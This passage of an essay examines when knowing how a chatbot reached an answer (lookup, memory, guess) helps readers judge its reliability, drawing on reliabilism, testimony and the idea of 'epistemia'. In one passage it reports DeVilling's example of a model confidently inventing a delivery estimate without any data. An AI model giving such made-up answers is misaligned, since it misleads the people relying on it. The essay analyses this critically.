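How much the route behind one answer helps predict whether the next is correct depends on how often the chatbot keeps the same route. If it picks one of the two routes at random each time, the next answer has a 67.5% chance of being correct, whatever the reader knows about the previous one. If it keeps the same route 80% of the time and the reader knows it has just used the better one, the next answer has an 84% chance. Even when the routes are random, a reader who knows which route produced an unchecked answer knows whether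 its chance of being correct is 95% or 40%.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers can be checked without knowing where they came from. If a model's answer is that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check it. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result is the same whether the model copied the proof, remembered it or worked it out. The reader still has to make sure the program checked the theorem they wanted, because a proof of a slightly different statement would pass too. The check also can't show who deserves credit for the proof.

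This is compatible with reliabilism, because the reader's belief now comes from the check, which is a reliable process. Nelson could likewise acquire a justified belief by having someone verify his mathematical claim. *Gerekçelendirme ve Güvenilirlikçilik* ("Justification and Reliabilism") goes further and argues that justification depends on evidence and reliable checking, and that forming the belief through a reliable process is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

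Checking is less conclusive for most facts. Nobody can calculate the year the Forth Bridge opened, so a reader has to check it against another source. That source may be a carefully edited encyclopedia, or a web page whose author copied the date from a chatbot. The reader then needs to know where the source's date came from, which may be easier to find out than where the AI's answer came from.

### When a track record is enough

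A track record can also make it unnecessary to know the origin. In the two-route example, after five correct answers out of five, the next one is 94% likely to be correct, compared with 95% for a reader who knows the route. Someone who asks the same kind of question every day could build this record in a week, without any access to the model.

But a track record applies only to the conditions under which it arose. For example, GPT-4o answered questions about American economic growth almost perfectly, but only for quarters before its training data ended. A user who relied on that record would have been badly misled about later quarters, while one who knew that the earlier answers came from memory could have predicted the drop.

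An average can also hide large differences between answers. If the chatbot uses each of the two routes half the time, its long-run accuracy will be about 67.5%, which doesn't match the accuracy of either route. A reader would need to know each answer's route to tell which answers are more reliable.

But knowing an answer's origin is useful only if that origin has a known track record. "The chatbot looked it up" is reassuring only because lookups in that reference work have given correct answers 95% of the time. Without such a figure, a reader who learns the origin still has to estimate how reliable it is.

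### Epistemia

Checking an answer takes effort, and fluent text may make that effort seem unnecessary. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) calls the resulting condition *epistemia*, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast chatbots with search engines. A search engine lists documents and leaves people to decide which to believe, whereas a chatbot searches, selects and explains, then delivers one finished answer. The researchers see a danger even when that answer is correct, because the user can skip the evaluation entirely. Such a user knows the answer in Goldman and Olsson's weak sense, but has learned nothing that would help them notice when the next one is wrong.

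The argument rests partly on a description of how models work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a model's writing to a random walk, in which each token leads to the next with a certain probability. True and false continuations come from the same probabilities, so in their view the two don't differ internally. They also divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that models diverge from people at each one. For example, at the stage where a person might notice that they don't know something, a model produces a confident answer. They argue that supplying documents makes a model more convincing but doesn't increase its knowledge.

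This description is accurate for the last step, in which the program picks a token, but it leaves out much of what determines the probabilities. Cheang and colleagues could use a model's hidden states to distinguish correct answers from most guesses. Most of the claims that Abbas and colleagues could label followed the altered passages, so documents constrain what models write. Associated hallucinations fit the description better, because models produce them in much the same way as recalled facts.

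The claim about readers could be true even if this account of models is too simple. A person can accept a well-grounded answer as passively as an invented one. Labeling an answer's source, for example as "from your documents", would not necessarily help, since people could accept the label just as uncritically. It would help only if it led them to consider whether those documents were current and reliable.

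### Testimony, instruments and indifference to truth

People also learn much of what they know by taking someone's word for it, which philosophers call *testimony*. An article in The Conversation gives the example of someone telling you it is raining. One view is that you need your own reasons to believe them, and another is that you may believe them unless something counts against it. The second view is harder to apply to a chatbot, because much of our default trust in people seems to depend on the fact that they normally mean what they say and take responsibility for it.

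*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate as people do. Citing Goldman, it replies that a system's output can be justified without understanding or intention if the system reliably tracks the truth. Marchal and colleagues work at Google, which has an interest in people trusting its models, but they set a demanding standard. A system must demonstrate its competence, let others test its claims and behave with intellectual virtue, supported by technical records of where information came from.

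If a chatbot isn't a speaker, it may be closer to an instrument. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes language models as cognitive artefacts, or tools that people use for thinking. We trust a thermometer because its past readings were accurate, but we also need to know when its readings are misleading, such as when it hangs in direct sunlight. Knowing an answer's origin helps in a similar way, because an accurate chatbot may become unreliable when its search function is off.

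However, a thermometer measures one thing, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost anything in the same fluent style. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus compares chatbots with more familiar sources of information and concludes that deciding whether to believe them is a new kind of challenge.

DeVilling takes a more critical view, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of *bullshit*. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about the impression their words make. DeVilling argues that training on human preferences makes models similarly indifferent to the truth, because it rewards answers that people like. If a user asks when a package will arrive, a model with no access to shipping data may reply that it should take three to five business days. Even if the package arrives on the fourth day, the answer wasn't based on any information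 about that package.

The example shows why a correct answer can still be a poor basis for trust. But the argument doesn't apply equally to all answers. Some training methods, such as RLCR, reward correctness directly, so truth can influence what a model learns to write. And a system can be reliable without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is. If the model had read the delivery date from the courier's database, the reader would have good reason to rely on that date.

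### When origin matters most

Knowing the origin is especially useful when there isn't time to check every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a researcher 200 answers, half from the route that is right 95% of the time and half from the one that is right 40% of the time, and the researcher has time to check only 100. On average, 5 answers from the better route and 60 from the weaker one will be wrong. Checking 100 answers at random would find about half of these 65 mistakes, while checking all 100 from the weaker route would find 60.

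Knowing the origin also matters when facts change. In January 2026, a chatbot answering from memory and one that looked at a current company page would both have correctly named Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO. After Enrique Lores took over in March, only the chatbot that looked it up would have named him instead. A reader who knows that an answer came from memory therefore has a reason to ask again later with web search on.

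A reader who has recorded the source can also revise an old belief when the source changes. Olsson similarly argues that people's reliably acquired true beliefs tend to be more stable, which helps with long-term plans, but that this advantage depends on keeping some track of where a belief came from.

Origin also matters when someone wants to reuse an answer, or the method behind it, in a new case. A model that calculated the 73 animals in Rick's problem can probably also handle a version with 16 cougars, whereas one that only remembered the number may answer 73 again. Goldberg's *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem* defends the value of reliability through the modal properties of beliefs, which concern how things would stand in other possible circumstances. A new case is often one of those circumstances. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a traveller that a ticket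 is refundable. If it read the rules for that fare, it can probably read the rules for the next one. If it guessed from what most airlines do, the traveller should check before buying another ticket.
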